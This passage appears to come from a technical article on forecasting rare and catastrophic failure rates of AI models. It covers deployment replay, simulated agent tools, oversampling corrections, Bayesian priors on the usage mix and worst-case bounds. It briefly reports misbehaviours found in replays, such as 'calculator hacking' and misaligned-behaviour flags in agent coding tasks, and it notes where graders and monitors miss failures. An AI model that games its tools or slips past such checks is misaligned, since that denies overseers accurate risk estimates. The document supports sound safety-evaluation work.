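The left side is the full forecast error. The first factor on the right compares two replays by the same model in the same environment, so it isolates the effect of the changed conversations. The second compares a replay with real use on conversations from the same deployment, so it isolates the effect of the environment. The two effects can partly or fully cancel. If the changed conversations doubled the forecast and the environment halved it, the forecast would be exactly right by luck.

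The environment caused most of the largest errors. With a perfect environment, the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5. Calculator hacking was off by a factor of 21, so the environment must account for a factor of at least eight in that case. Williams and colleagues suspect the main cause was a difference between the software that generated the test replies and the software that serves real users. They have since fixed this difference.

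From one release to the next, the change in what people asked shifted none of the 20 rates by more than a factor of about 2.5, which is reassuring for anyone worried about the mix. But this is limited evidence about catastrophes, because all 20 misbehaviours were common enough to count in ordinary chat and the forecast covered one step between similar models. If a failure occurs mostly in a tiny category, like the imaginary assistant's agent tasks, its rate is much more sensitive to changes in the mix. Williams and colleagues also warn against taking their results as evidence that replay would still work after a sudden change in what models can do.

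Replay also differs from real use because the old model wrote the earlier replies in each recorded conversation. The new model would have written different ones, and the user might have reacted differently. In preliminary experiments, simulating several turns did not meaningfully improve the forecasts, so the study simulated only one reply per conversation.

### Variation within a single deployment

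Misbehaviour rates also change while the same model is in use. Williams and colleagues compared week-to-week variation within a deployment with the change between deployments. They left out weeks with few conversations, and all of GPT-5.4, whose data covered only two weeks. The median variation within a deployment was larger than the median change between deployments. The change between deployments was larger only for the misbehaviours that varied most, roughly the top quarter.

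For a typical misbehaviour, the rate could depend more on the week chosen than on the model. Part of this variation comes from changes OpenAI made to the models' standing instructions and other settings during the deployments, rather than from the mix of use. Either way, a failure rate from a replay applies to a particular period, so a developer should report the dates with it.

Williams and colleagues sampled from long periods to cover seasonal changes, but concluded that the most recent conversations might have given better forecasts. Using only recent conversations leaves fewer examples of rare categories. If the imaginary assistant handles ten million uses a week, one week's log has only about 1,000 agent tasks.

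### Replaying agent tasks

Long agent tasks are the hardest to replay, and in the worked example they cause most of the failures. An agent may use tools hundreds of times, and its next step depends on files, websites and services that have changed since the original task. Running an unreleased model on the live systems could cause the harm the test is meant to predict.

OpenAI's solution is to have another language model simulate the tools' responses. In a trial on about 120,000 coding tasks by OpenAI staff, researchers gave this simulator the record of the original task, a copy of the code from that time, a database of past tool responses, and read-only access to network services. A judge then saw a real and a simulated continuation of the same task and tried to pick the real one. The judge wrongly picked the simulation 49.5% of the time, about what guessing would produce, compared with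 11.6% when the simulator lacked the extra materials.

That is a large improvement, but only in how realistic typical continuations look. The record of the original task helps less when the new model takes a very different path, as it often will in a catastrophic failure. If the old model never tried to delete a database, the simulated result of deleting it is a guess.

Replaying only the last stretch of a conversation is also a more serious limitation when tasks are long. OpenAI says, in describing its safeguards for long-running models, that an evaluation should match both the length and the distribution of tasks in real use.

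OpenAI has continued to use the method for agents. Its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) has a section on forecasting misaligned behaviour by replaying internal coding traffic. According to Futurum Group's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra*, the simulation covered more than 54,000 tasks, and Astra produced about half as many high-severity flags as GPT-5.6 Sol.

For the imaginary assistant, 54,000 agent tasks would produce about 54 failures, enough for a good estimate of that category's failure rate. But replaying only agent tasks doesn't measure how common they are, so to get the total failure rate, the developer still has to multiply the category's rate by its share of all use, as in the weighted sum.

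### Failures too rare to appear in a replay

The biggest weakness of plain replay is that it needs a huge sample to find a rare failure. Williams and colleagues give the example of a catastrophe that happens once in ten million conversations. In a million replays the expected number of cases is 0.1, and the probability of seeing none is

(1 − 10⁻⁷)^1,000,000 ≈ e^(−0.1) ≈ 0.90

The developer would need about 30 million replays to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one case. OpenAI makes the same calculation for 100,000 replays and finds that the true rate has to be about 3 in 100,000 to give the same chance. The company says its experiments could not be expected to measure anything rarer than one in 200,000 messages.

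The search for new kinds of misbehaviour has a similar limit. The audit found none in the 700,000 real conversations with GPT-5.4. Williams and colleagues had calculated in advance that this result would rule out, with 95% confidence, any new kind more common than about one in 35,000. The calculation assumes that the audit catches anything that occurs at least ten times and that there are at most ten new kinds to find. Calculator hacking, the only new misbehaviour they know of in the whole period, was common enough for the audit to find when they replayed the GPT-5.1 release.

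A replay without failures still gives a confidence bound, and it needs no separate estimate of the shares. After 40,000 replays with no failures, the 95% bound on the total failure rate is about 7.5 × 10⁻⁵, less than a third of the Fay–Feuer bound for the imaginary assistant from the same number of tests. The replay bound is lower because nine-tenths of the replays are chat, compared with a quarter of the tests behind the Fay–Feuer bound. But even a million replays with no failures would give a bound of 3 × 10⁻⁶, about 23 times the assistant's true total.

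Grading errors also matter more when failures are rare. If the grader wrongly flags one harmless reply in 100,000, a million replays will produce about ten false alarms and, on average, 0.1 real catastrophes. People can check the ten flagged replies by hand, but the unflagged ones are too many to search for failures the grader missed. Comparing the forecast with real use after release would not reveal these errors, because the same grader makes the same mistakes both times.

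### Oversampling with a correction

Williams and colleagues suggest that future versions could replay risky conversations more often than they occur and then correct for the bias. The standard correction divides each failure by the probability of selecting its conversation. Suppose the log has N conversations. The developer selects conversation i for replay with a known probability π_i, and records y_i = 1 if the model fails and y_i = 0 if it doesn't. The estimated total failure rate is

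T̂ = (1/N) × Σ y_i / π_i

where the sum runs over the conversations selected. A conversation with a one-in-ten chance of selection counts ten times, standing in for the nine like it that the developer left out. On average the estimate is right for the log as a whole, provided that every conversation has some chance of selection.

Now suppose that the developer sorts the log into categories. Category k has N_k conversations, of which the developer replays n_k at random and sees x_k failures. The selection probability is π_k = n_k/N_k, so each failure in the category counts N_k/n_k times, and the formula becomes

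T̂ = (1/N) × Σ (N_k/n_k) x_k = Σ (N_k/N) × (x_k/n_k)

The fraction N_k/N is category k's share of the log, and x_k/n_k is the category's estimated failure rate, so this is again the weighted sum Σ w_k θ̂_k. A developer who oversamples the dangerous conversations therefore still needs category weights, but gets their values from the log.

Oversampling agent tasks makes a great difference for the imaginary assistant. A log of 100 million conversations would contain about 10,000 agent tasks. A uniform sample of 110,000 conversations would include about 11 of them and would most likely show no failures. If the developer instead replays every agent task and one in a thousand of the other conversations, it runs about the same number of replays but can expect ten agent failures. Each failure adds 10⁻⁸ to the estimate, so ten add 10⁻⁷, which is the agent tasks' true contribution to the total.

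The other conversations are still a problem because each failure among them counts a thousand times. A single one would add 10⁻⁵ to the estimate, making it about a hundred times larger. The chance of this is only about 0.3%, so the developer will almost always miss the 22% of the total that comes from chat, coding and medical crises, and will otherwise greatly overestimate the total. The estimate is correct on average over many repetitions, but the developer runs the evaluation only once.

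Unlike weighting with shares from a survey or another company's traffic, this method can cope with bad sorting. Suppose the software that looks for agent tasks misses a tenth of them. Those 1,000 tasks stay among the other conversations, where the developer replays about one of them and counts it a thousand times if it fails. The estimate is still right on average, but the one replayed task will nearly always succeed, so the estimate will usually be too low by the missing tenth. Better sorting reduces this error. OpenAI's LASER method combines simple classifiers with reasoning models to find the conversations most worth evaluating. To estimate a failure rate from such a search, the developer would have to know each conversation's chance of selection.

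Oversampling dangerous answers, as Angell and colleagues do, is a different technique that does not use category shares. In *Predicting rare LLM failures with 30× fewer rollouts*, Pernice and Aranguri use a blend of a small model and a less safe variant, and need about a thirtieth of the usual number of samples. Methods like these estimate how often the model fails on given inputs. A developer could combine them with replay to find failures that a single reply per conversation would miss, but would still need the log to estimate how often those inputs occur.

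The correction can only restore the log's mix. If the share of agent tasks rises after release, the oversampled replay will underestimate the total by as much as the ordinary weighted sum does. And if the new model attracts a kind of task that the old one could not do, the log contains no examples to oversample. Williams and colleagues accept that their proposed correction would not be enough in that case. OpenAI presents replay as a complement to adversarial testing and targeted work on rare risks.

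## The case for giving the mix a probability distribution

A traffic log is a sample, so the shares estimated from it have sampling error, and the relative error is largest for rare categories. If a log of 100,000 uses contains ten agent tasks, another log of the same length could easily contain six or fifteen. Bayesian statisticians handle this by putting a probability distribution over possible deployment mixes instead of using a single list of shares. Each mix implies a total failure rate, so this also gives a probability distribution for the total failure rate.

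Reliability engineers gave the mix a probability distribution before anyone applied the idea to language models. Pietrantuono, Popov and Russo (2020), in *Reliability assessment of service-based software under operational profile uncertainty*, start from the well-known problem that predictions from operational testing are trustworthy only if the operational profile is accurate. Their two-stage Bayesian method divides the inputs into categories and treats the profile as uncertain. They tried it on real web services.

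### From traffic counts to a distribution for the total

A Bayesian analysis starts with a prior, which is a distribution describing what the developer believes about the shares before seeing the log. The log turns the prior into a posterior, which describes what the developer should believe afterwards. For a list of shares that adds up to 1, the usual prior is a Dirichlet distribution. It works like a set of imaginary observations: s of them in total, with a fraction t_k in category k. If the log has M uses, of which m_k fall in category k, the posterior is another Dirichlet distribution, with m_k + s t_k observations in category k. The average share under the posterior is

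E[w_k] = (m_k + s t_k)/(M + s)

The number s therefore sets how much data it takes to outweigh the prior. As *A robust Bayesian approach to modelling epistemic uncertainty in common-cause failure models* (2013) explains for the same formula, the prior counts for more than the data when there are much fewer than s observations, the two count equally when there are s, and the data count for more when there are more than s.

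Each category's failure rate can be estimated the same way, with two outcomes, failure and success, so the Dirichlet distribution becomes a beta distribution. If the prior is equivalent to α failures and β successes, and n_k tests in category k produce x_k failures, the posterior is Beta(α + x_k, β + n_k − x_k).

A computer draws a complete mix from the posterior for the shares, draws a failure rate for each category, and calculates the overall failure rate, T = Σ w_k θ_k. It repeats this many thousands of times. The middle 95% of the results span a 95% credible interval, so T has a 95% probability of lying inside it if the priors and the model are right.

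Suppose the imaginary assistant's log of 100,000 uses contains ten agent tasks. A prior that counts as one extra observation shifts the interval for their share slightly, depending on which category gets that observation. An interval wide enough to cover every choice runs from about 4.8 × 10⁻⁵ to 1.84 × 10⁻⁴. If the category failure rates are fixed at their true values, agent tasks contribute between 4.8 × 10⁻⁸ and 1.84 × 10⁻⁷ to the total failure rate, and the other three categories contribute 2.9 × 10⁻⁸. The total then runs from 7.7 × 10⁻⁸ to 2.1 × 10⁻⁷, a range of nearly a factor of three from uncertainty about the mix alone.

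### How errors in shares and rates combine

If errors in the shares are independent of errors in the rates, the average total is the sum of average share times average rate. *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance* (2021) uses this formula. With independent rates and a Dirichlet posterior for the shares, the variance is

Var(T) = Σ E[w_k²] Var(θ_k) + (Σ w̄_k θ̄_k² − T̄²)/(M + s + 1)

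where a bar marks an average. The first term is the testing error, almost the same as the variance in poststratification. The second is the error from the log, which poststratification leaves out.

T̄² is subtracted because the shares add up to 1, so a larger share for one category means smaller shares for others. If every category had the same failure rate, the mix would not matter and the second term would be zero. The 2021 paper drops the terms that link one category to another, which would leave some variance even in that case. The omission makes little difference for the imaginary assistant, because T̄² is about 6,000 times smaller than the sum it is subtracted from.

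When one category dominates the total, there is a simpler approximation. Let c_w be the standard error of that category's share divided by the share itself, and c_θ the same for its failure rate. Because the errors are independent, the average of w²θ² is the average of w² times the average of θ², so the squared relative error of the product is

c² = (1 + c_w²)(1 + c_θ²) − 1 = c_w² + c_θ² + c_w² c_θ²

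Multiplying the agent-task share by its failure rate gives an estimate whose squared relative error is the sum of the two squared relative errors plus their product. For a count of m rare events, the squared relative error is about 1/m. Ten agent tasks in the log and ten failures in 10,000 test runs give 0.1 + 0.1 + 0.01 = 0.21, or a relative error of 46%. Either source of error alone would give 32%. Sampling the share and the failure rate together, while holding the other categories fixed, gives a 95% interval of roughly 6 × 10⁻⁸ to 2.4 × 10⁻⁷ for the total failure rate.

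The developer can also use the formula to decide where to spend money. Even unlimited testing of agent tasks would leave the 32% error from the log. Ten times as many test runs and a log ten times as long would reduce the relative error to 14%. For a company that already stores its traffic, the longer log may cost much less than the extra runs.

This assumes that the uses in the log are independent and correctly sorted, which is doubtful for rare categories. Zhao (2026), in *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models*, warns that requests from the same users or incidents are linked, so 2,000 of them can contain much less information than 2,000 independent ones. If the ten agent tasks came from two customers, five from each, they would provide about as much information as two independent observations. The squared relative error of the share would then be 0.5, and the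 combined error would be 81%.

The rates also need priors, and for categories without failures the prior can determine the answer. Suppose the developer starts with a uniform prior for everyday chat, in which every failure rate from 0 to 1 is equally likely, and then runs 10,000 tests without a failure. The posterior average is about 10⁻⁴. Multiplied by chat's share of 0.9, that adds 9 × 10⁻⁵ to the total, about 700 times the true figure. The same problem inflated the Fay–Feuer bound, and a Bayesian prior doesn't remove it. *A Safety Framework for Critical Systems Utilising Deep Neural Networks* (2020) warns of the opposite error, in which the unjustified assumptions in uniform and similar priors make the result dangerously optimistic when failures are rare. The direction of the error depends on the true rate, which the developer doesn't know.

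### The chance of no failures

The average of T is all a developer needs to predict the average number of failures. To predict the chance of having none, the developer needs the whole distribution. If the uses are independent once T is known, the chance of no failure in N uses is

R(N) = E[(1 − T)^N] ≈ E[e^(−NT)]

Suppose the developer is about to launch an agent product. There is a 90% chance that nobody uses it and a 10% chance that it reaches a share of 0.001, ten times the share in the worked example. The average share is still 0.0001, and the average total failure rate is still 1.29 × 10⁻⁷. Over ten million uses, the developer should expect 1.29 failures, just as if the share were known to be 0.0001.

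| Over ten million uses | Share known to be 0.0001 | Share either 0 or 0.001 |
|---|---|---|
| Average number of failures | 1.29 | 1.29 |
| Chance of no failures | 28% | 67% |
| Chance of five or more failures | 1% | 10% |

If the product flops, failures are unlikely, and if it succeeds, there will probably be about ten. Putting the average of T into the formula would give a 28% chance of no failures, which is much too low. Using the average always underestimates this chance, because the curve e^(−NT) bends upwards. Tunctürk and colleagues use the simpler calculation for this reason and call it conservative, but it is conservative only about whether any failure happens. In this example, it understates the chance of a run of failures, which may matter more to a regulator or an insurer, by a factor of about ten.

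The same calculation is possible without a full prior for the failure rate. *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (2025) considers an assessor who gives only the probability that the rate lies in each of several intervals. The method finds the lowest chance of success on the next m uses across all priors that fit those probabilities.

### A set of priors instead of one

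A single Dirichlet prior is a problem when a category never appears in the log, because the category's estimated share is then s t_k/(M + s), which is the developer's own guess t_k scaled down. With no log at all, the estimate is the guess itself, as *Interval Estimation for Conditional Failure Rates of Transmission Lines with Limited Samples* (2016) points out for the same model in power engineering.

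The estimate also depends on how the developer divides the traffic into categories. A common choice is to add one imaginary observation to each category. After 100,000 uses, a category that never appeared then gets an estimated share of about 1 in 100,000. If the developer splits that category into ten subcategories, together they get about 10 in 100,000, even though the traffic is the same.

The statistician Peter Walley's solution, the imprecise Dirichlet model, is to fix only the number of imaginary observations and consider every way of dividing them among the categories. Hutter (2009), in *Practical Robust Estimators for the Imprecise Dirichlet Model*, gives the resulting range for the average share:

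m_k/(M + s) ≤ E[w_k] ≤ (m_k + s)/(M + s)

Walley suggests a value of s between 1 and 2. For a category that never appeared, the range runs from 0 to s/(M + s), however finely the developer divides the category. With s = 1 and 100,000 logged uses, the top of the range is 10⁻⁵. If tests show that the model fails one time in ten in this category, a share of 10⁻⁵ would add 10⁻⁶ to the total, nearly eight times the imaginary assistant's whole failure rate.

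This range shows only how the choice of prior affects the average. It leaves out sampling error, which is the larger problem in any log of reasonable size, so it is much too narrow to be read as a confidence interval. For the ten agent tasks, the range runs from 1.0 × 10⁻⁴ to 1.1 × 10⁻⁴, while the 95% interval is nearly 14 times as wide. For the category that never appeared, even the prior that puts the whole imaginary observation in it leaves a 5% chance that the share is above 3 × 10⁻⁵, three times the top of that category's range.

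Hutter shows how to include both. The developer calculates a credible interval for every prior in the set and takes the lowest and highest endpoints. With s = 1, this gives 4.8 × 10⁻⁵ to 1.84 × 10⁻⁴ for the agent tasks, the interval used in the worked example. This is exactly the standard confidence interval for ten cases in 100,000, so a developer who distrusts Bayesian priors would get the same numbers.

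### HIP-LLM

Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues apply sets of priors to language models in a method called HIP-LLM, which arranges the categories in a hierarchy. Their experiments treat coding and reasoning as separate domains, each with two categories taken from public benchmarks. The coding categories are basic Python problems and data-science problems, and the reasoning categories are two kinds of reading comprehension.

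Within a domain, every category's success rate comes from one beta distribution with mean μ and strength ν. A high ν means that the categories probably have similar success rates, so the estimate for a category with few tests draws more on results from the rest of the domain. The developer doesn't know μ or ν, so μ gets a Beta(a, b) prior and ν gets a gamma prior with shape c and rate d. The developer can use ranges for a, b, c and d instead of exact values. In the experiments, a and b range from 1 to 12, and c and d from 1 to 25. The computer tries 160 combinations per domain, draws 3,000 samples for each, and reports the lowest and highest curves as an envelope.

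Most of this uncertainty concerns the failure rates. The framework allows the shares to have a probability distribution too, but the shares are fixed numbers in the theorems and experiments. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues set them in proportion to the sizes of the benchmarks, not from real traffic. They say this was only for demonstration and call their treatment of uncertainty about use "simplified".

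The researchers did vary the mix of two reading tests by hand, setting the share of RACE-H to 0.10, 0.517 and 0.90. RACE-H has multiple-choice questions from high-school exams, and the other test, BoolQ, has yes/no questions. OpenAI's GPT-4o answered 90.9% of BoolQ and 55.2% of RACE-H correctly, while Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 90% and 84%. The failure rates below are weighted sums of the observed scores, not the full envelopes.

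| Share of RACE-H | GPT-4o failure rate | Sonnet 4.5 failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 12.7% | 10.6% |
| 0.517 | 27.6% | 13.1% |
| 0.90 | 41.2% | 15.4% |

GPT-4o and Sonnet 4.5 look similar when RACE-H is rare in the mix, but when it is common, GPT-4o fails nearly three times as often. GPT-4o's envelopes were well separated, so the choice of mix mattered more than all the uncertainty about priors and test results. Sonnet 4.5's envelopes overlapped heavily. A developer could have predicted this difference from the gap between each model's two scores.

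Another experiment used simulated data with a known success rate of 58.6%. The researchers changed the true shares by up to 20% to imitate an imperfect traffic estimate. With a few hundred tests per category, the 90% interval was 54.2% to 60.5%, close to the 54.5% to 61.0% from the true shares. This is mildly reassuring for common categories. But a share based on ten agent tasks has a standard error of 32%, which is larger than any change the experiment tested.

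Some of the paper's other numbers are inconsistent. In the version of this experiment with more data, HIP-LLM's medians for both the disturbed and true shares fall below their own 90% intervals, which is impossible. The paper also gives every model at least about an 80% chance of succeeding on the next task, but GPT-4o's scores average about 68% when weighted by the paper's own shares. These problems don't affect the table above, which depends only on the reported scores.

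A bigger limitation for catastrophic risk is that HIP-LLM assumes tasks are independent, each starting in a new session. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues explicitly exclude long agent workflows because one step affects the next, but these workflows are the imaginary assistant's most dangerous category.

### Three models and nine chemicals

Tunctürk and colleagues extended HIP-LLM to systems in which several models work together. In the system they tested, three models separately read the same page about a chemical, and a program keeps each hazard statement that at least two of them report. They ran each model ten times on each of nine chemicals, and three of the 270 calls were lost to server errors.

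They used HIP-LLM to estimate each model's failure rate on chemicals with one hazard statement and on chemicals with several. They then calculated how often at least two models would fail together, and added a one-in-1,000 chance that the voting program fails. When 20% of requests were for single-statement chemicals, the system's failure rate was between 3.6% and 6.2%. Voting protected against the worst model but did not clearly beat the best one, GPT-5-mini, whose range was 0.05% to 3.6%.

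To see how much the mix mattered, they let the share of single-statement chemicals vary from 0.05 to 0.35 instead of fixing it at 0.20. The envelope widened from 0.0264 to 0.0382. It is easy to reconstruct the wider one. The system's failure rate is between 0.0010 and 0.0336 on single-statement chemicals and between 0.0443 and 0.0691 on the rest. The lowest total combines the low rates with the largest share of easy chemicals, and the highest total does the reverse:

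0.35 × 0.0010 + 0.65 × 0.0443 ≈ 0.029

0.05 × 0.0336 + 0.95 × 0.0691 ≈ 0.067

With the share held fixed, the envelope was already about 70% as wide as when the share varied. Tunctürk and colleagues conclude that, for this illustrative range, the limited test evidence matters more than the uncertainty about use.

That conclusion depends on the range they chose. They give the imprecise Dirichlet formula for estimating shares from a log, but they had no log and assumed the shares instead. With s = 1, the formula would produce a range as wide as 0.05 to 0.35 only for a log of two or three requests. With a hundred requests, the range would be about 0.01 wide, although the sampling error would still be large.

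The envelope also makes the test evidence look stronger than it is. It is a range of averages over different priors, not a credible interval, so it leaves out sampling error. It also treats ten runs on the same chemical as ten independent tests, though the real amount of evidence is somewhere between nine and 267 observations. When the researchers counted each chemical once, the system's envelope ran from 4.8% to 40.7%, about 14 times as wide as before, which makes the extra width from the mix trivial by comparison.

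Borrowing between categories also had a visible effect. None of the three models failed on a single-statement chemical in 18 to 20 runs each, but the upper ends of their ranges in that category were 7.6%, 11.5% and 13.7%, ranked in the same order as their failures on the harder chemicals. This is reasonable if the two categories are alike. For the imaginary assistant, whose agent tasks fail 100,000 times as often as its chats, borrowing could make chat look far too dangerous or agent tasks far too safe.

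Both studies concern ordinary errors, such as wrong answers and missing hazard statements, and most of the failure rates they estimate are between a few per cent and 60%. Neither tests whether the method works for catastrophes, where the failure rate might be hundreds of thousands of times lower and most of it might come from a category with ten entries in the log. The arithmetic is the same for lower rates, but the estimate depends far more on the priors and on a few logged uses.

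### Uses that are not in the log

Critics can object that a log covers only past use. A Dirichlet posterior narrows as the log grows, and with a billion logged uses it would give the share of agent tasks almost exactly, but only for last month's customers. As with replay, the log contains none of the tasks that only the next model will be able to do.

*A Safety Framework for Critical Systems Utilising Deep Neural Networks* calls changes in the operational profile a major challenge for any argument that a system is safe because it has worked well in the past. *Robust Dynamic Selection of Tested Modules in Software Testing* suggests using similar software and market research to estimate the profile before release, but says these give only a rough estimate. According to City, University of London, where Popov works, earlier operation counts as evidence under standards such as IEC 61508, which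 covers safety-critical electronics, only if it took place in a similar environment. The university presents his paper with Pietrantuono and Russo as a way to use evidence that engineers would otherwise have to ignore. The paper discusses profiles that differ from the one in testing and profiles that keep changing.

Defenders of the Bayesian approach can discount old data. Suppose the developer counts each logged use as a tenth of a new one. The log of 100,000 uses with ten agent tasks then counts as 10,000 uses with one agent task. With one imaginary observation as before, the 95% interval for the share of agent tasks widens to between 2.5 × 10⁻⁶ and 5.6 × 10⁻⁴, and the total runs from 3.1 × 10⁻⁸ to 5.9 × 10⁻⁷. For a category that never appeared, the top of the imprecise Dirichlet range rises tenfold, to 10⁻⁴.

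The developer can also widen the prior by raising s, the number of imaginary observations. With s at 1,000 and the full log, the average share of agent tasks could range from 0.0001 to 0.01, and at the upper end the total is nearly 80 times its true value. The log still determines the lower end, but the upper end depends almost entirely on the developer's choice of s.

Both adjustments make the interval reflect the uncertainty better, but neither adds information about new uses. Discounting keeps the estimate centred near the old share, even when everyone expects agent tasks to grow. A developer who expects growth should build that into the distribution, as in the example of the agent product with a 10% chance of success. The 10% is a judgement, but other people can see it and argue with it, whereas a single share of 0.0001 would conceal it. The calculation also shows what the 10% implies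 for the chance of several failures.

Zhao, who also worked on HIP-LLM, proposes rules for keeping such a distribution up to date. The developer should date it, list the gaps in its coverage, and state which changes would require a new estimate. It should be judged by whether it helps predict what happens in later use. Zhao accepts that some frequencies are impossible to defend, because records are incomplete, privacy rules restrict them, and important groups of tasks are sparse. In those cases, Zhao proposes using a set of plausible mixes instead of a precise distribution.

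## The case for bounding the total over every plausible mix

A developer who cannot defend a precise distribution for the mix may still be able to rule some mixes out. If nobody thinks that agent tasks could pass 1% of use in the next year, the developer can discard every mix in which they do. The mixes that remain are the plausible set. Each of them implies a total failure rate, and the developer reports the highest:

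T_max = the largest value of Σ w_k θ_k over every mix in the plausible set

The developer does not have to decide which mixes in the set are more likely. If the real mix is in the set and the category failure rates are right, the total cannot exceed T_max. Mathematicians call this kind of problem distributionally robust optimisation, and the survey *Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2024) covers many ways to define the set.

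The table gives the result for five plausible sets around the imaginary assistant's mix. The category failure rates stay at their true values, so only the mix is uncertain.

| Plausible set | Agent-task share in the worst mix | Highest total (T_max) | Multiple of 1.29 × 10⁻⁷ |
|---|---|---|---|
| No share more than doubles | 0.0002 | 2.5 × 10⁻⁷ | 1.9 |
| Separate limits on each share | 0.0005 | 5.5 × 10⁻⁷ | 4.2 |
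| At most 0.001 of traffic changes category | 0.0011 | 1.13 × 10⁻⁶ | 8.8 |
| Kullback–Leibler divergence of at most 0.01 | 0.0038 | 3.8 × 10⁻⁶ | 29 |
| Any mix at all | 1 | 10⁻³ | 7,800 |

The first four all sound like modest allowances for error, but their results differ by a factor of 15.

### Limits on each share

The most direct way to define the plausible set is to put a lower and an upper limit on each category's share of traffic. To find the worst mix, the developer starts every category at its lower limit. The developer then adds traffic to the category with the highest failure rate until it reaches its upper limit, then to the category with the next highest rate, and so on until the shares add up to 1. No other mix in the set has a higher total, because moving traffic to a safer category always lowers it.

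Here is the calculation with invented limits:

| Category | Lower limit | Upper limit | Share in the worst mix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyday chat | 0.8 | 0.95 | 0.8 |
| Coding | 0.05 | 0.2 | 0.1975 |
| Medical crises | 0.0005 | 0.002 | 0.002 |
| Long unsupervised agent tasks | 0.00005 | 0.0005 | 0.0005 |

The total for the worst mix is 5.5 × 10⁻⁷. Filling the safest categories first gives the lowest total, 6.9 × 10⁻⁸.

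Agent tasks account for 91% of the highest total, so doubling their upper limit would nearly double that total. Doubling the upper limit for coding would not change it. A developer who has only an afternoon to work on the limits should use it on the one for agent tasks.

### A limit on how much traffic moves

A developer may instead have a best estimate of the mix and believe that at most a fraction r of the traffic is in the wrong category. Statisticians call this fraction the total variation distance between the two mixes. It is half the sum of the absolute differences between their shares. The worst error moves all of r from the safest category to the most dangerous one, so, as long as the safest category has that much traffic to lose,

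T_max = T + r(θ_max − θ_min)

With r = 0.001, this is 1.29 × 10⁻⁷ + 0.001 × (10⁻³ − 10⁻⁸) ≈ 1.13 × 10⁻⁶. *Conformance as a Distribution* (deVadoss, 2026) uses the same formula to bound how far an AI system's failure rate in use can differ from its rate under the mix its developer declared to a regulator.

A tenth of a percentage point is a strict limit for anyone measuring traffic. The shares in *From Production Traffic to Post-Training* stayed within three percentage points. If three percentage points of the imaginary assistant's traffic moved from chat to agent tasks, the total would be 3.0 × 10⁻⁵, more than 230 times the baseline.

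### A limit on how much each share can grow

Suppose no share can exceed c times its estimate. The worst mix again comes from filling the most dangerous categories first. With c = 2, agent tasks rise to 0.0002, medical crises to 0.002 and coding to 0.1978, which leaves 0.8 for chat. The total is 2.5 × 10⁻⁷.

Doubling the dangerous categories has the same effect as throwing away the safest half of the traffic and keeping the rest. T_max is therefore the average failure rate in the worst half of the traffic, or in general in the worst fraction α = 1/c. Investors use the same quantity, under the name conditional value at risk, for the average loss in the worst α of cases. It has a convenient formula:

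T_max = the smallest value, over all numbers η, of η + (1/α) Σ w_k max(θ_k − η, 0)

The best η is the failure rate of the category on the border of the worst fraction. Here that category is chat, because the worst half of the traffic consists of all the other categories and some of the chat. With η = 10⁻⁸, the formula gives 10⁻⁸ + 2 × 1.19 × 10⁻⁷ ≈ 2.5 × 10⁻⁷.

*Worst-case sensitivity* (2020) describes the cap and its connection to conditional value at risk. *Robustness Measures in Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2025) adds a lower limit, which also keeps shares from shrinking too much. A rule that no share may fall by more than half would not affect the imaginary assistant, whose chat share falls only from 0.9 to 0.8.

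Under the cap, T_max can never be more than c times T, whatever the category failure rates are. Each share is at most c times its estimate, so each term in the sum is also at most c times its estimate.

### A limit on the Kullback–Leibler divergence

Statisticians often measure the difference between two distributions with the Kullback–Leibler divergence. If v_k is category k's share in an alternative mix, the divergence from the estimated mix is

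D = Σ v_k ln(v_k/w_k)

D is zero when the mixes are identical and grows as they become more different. The plausible set contains every mix for which D is at most some number δ.

Dupuis, Katsoulakis and colleagues (2018), in *Sensitivity Analysis for Rare Events based on Rényi Divergence*, give a formula for problems of this type. In the notation used here, it is

T_max = the smallest value, over all λ > 0, of λ[δ + ln Σ w_k e^(θ_k/λ)]

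Multiplying each share by e^(θ_k/λ) and rescaling the shares to sum to 1 gives the worst mix. For δ = 0.01, the best λ is about 2.75 × 10⁻⁴, which makes the multiplier about 38 for agent tasks, 1.04 for medical crises and almost exactly 1 for coding and chat.

Nearly all the change goes into one category, so the problem is almost the same as finding the worst probability of a single rare event. Blanchet and Murthy (2016), in *On distributionally robust extreme value analysis*, solve that problem with one equation. For a category whose share rises from w to v while the others shrink in proportion, it is

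v ln(v/w) + (1 − v) ln((1 − v)/(1 − w)) = δ

With w = 0.0001 and δ = 0.01, v is about 0.0038, and the total is about 3.8 × 10⁻⁶.

A δ of 0.01 is hard to interpret by itself. Under the same limit, coding could grow from 9.9% of use to about 14%. An analyst who chose δ with common categories in mind would probably think it allowed only mild shifts, and would not notice that it also let agent tasks grow 38-fold.

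Analysts often replace the exact answer with an approximation that uses the mean and standard deviation:

T_max ≈ T + √(2δV), where V = Σ w_k θ_k² − T²

V is the variance of the failure rate across uses, about 10⁻¹⁰ here. The approximation gives 1.5 × 10⁻⁶, or 12 times the baseline instead of 29. Dupuis and colleagues recommend it for events that are not rare. For the imaginary assistant, it is accurate only when δ is far smaller than the agent-task share. At δ = 10⁻⁶, it gets the increase right to within about 2%.

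*Robust Sensitivity Analysis for Stochastic Systems* (Lam, 2013) develops expansions for small δ because the exact worst case is hard to compute in complicated random systems. With four or four hundred categories, a computer finds the exact answer immediately, so a developer has no reason to accept the expansion's approximation error.

### Why small categories can grow so much

The next table shows how many times larger a category's share can become under three of the limits.

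| Estimated share | No share more than doubles | At most 0.001 of traffic moves | Divergence of at most 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2 | 1.01 | 1.45 |
| 0.0001 | 2 | 11 | 38 |
| 0.000001 | 2 | 1,001 | 1,570 |

If each category's share of traffic can grow by at most a given factor, the total can grow by at most that factor too. Limiting the absolute change in each share doesn't cap the total's relative increase, because an amount of traffic that is negligible for chat can be many times the size of a rare category. The Kullback–Leibler limit behaves more like an absolute limit when a category's share is small.

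The worst case also depends on which measure of difference between mixes is used. *Distributionally robust tail bounds based on Wasserstein distance and f-divergence* (Birghila, Aigner and Engelke, 2021) works out how fast a rare event's worst-case probability grows under a large family of such measures, including the chi-squared divergence, Σ (v_k − w_k)²/w_k. A chi-squared limit of 0.02 allows about the same small changes as a Kullback–Leibler limit of 0.01, but it lets the agent-task share grow only 15-fold instead of 38-fold, and a share of one in a million 142-fold instead of 1,570-fold.

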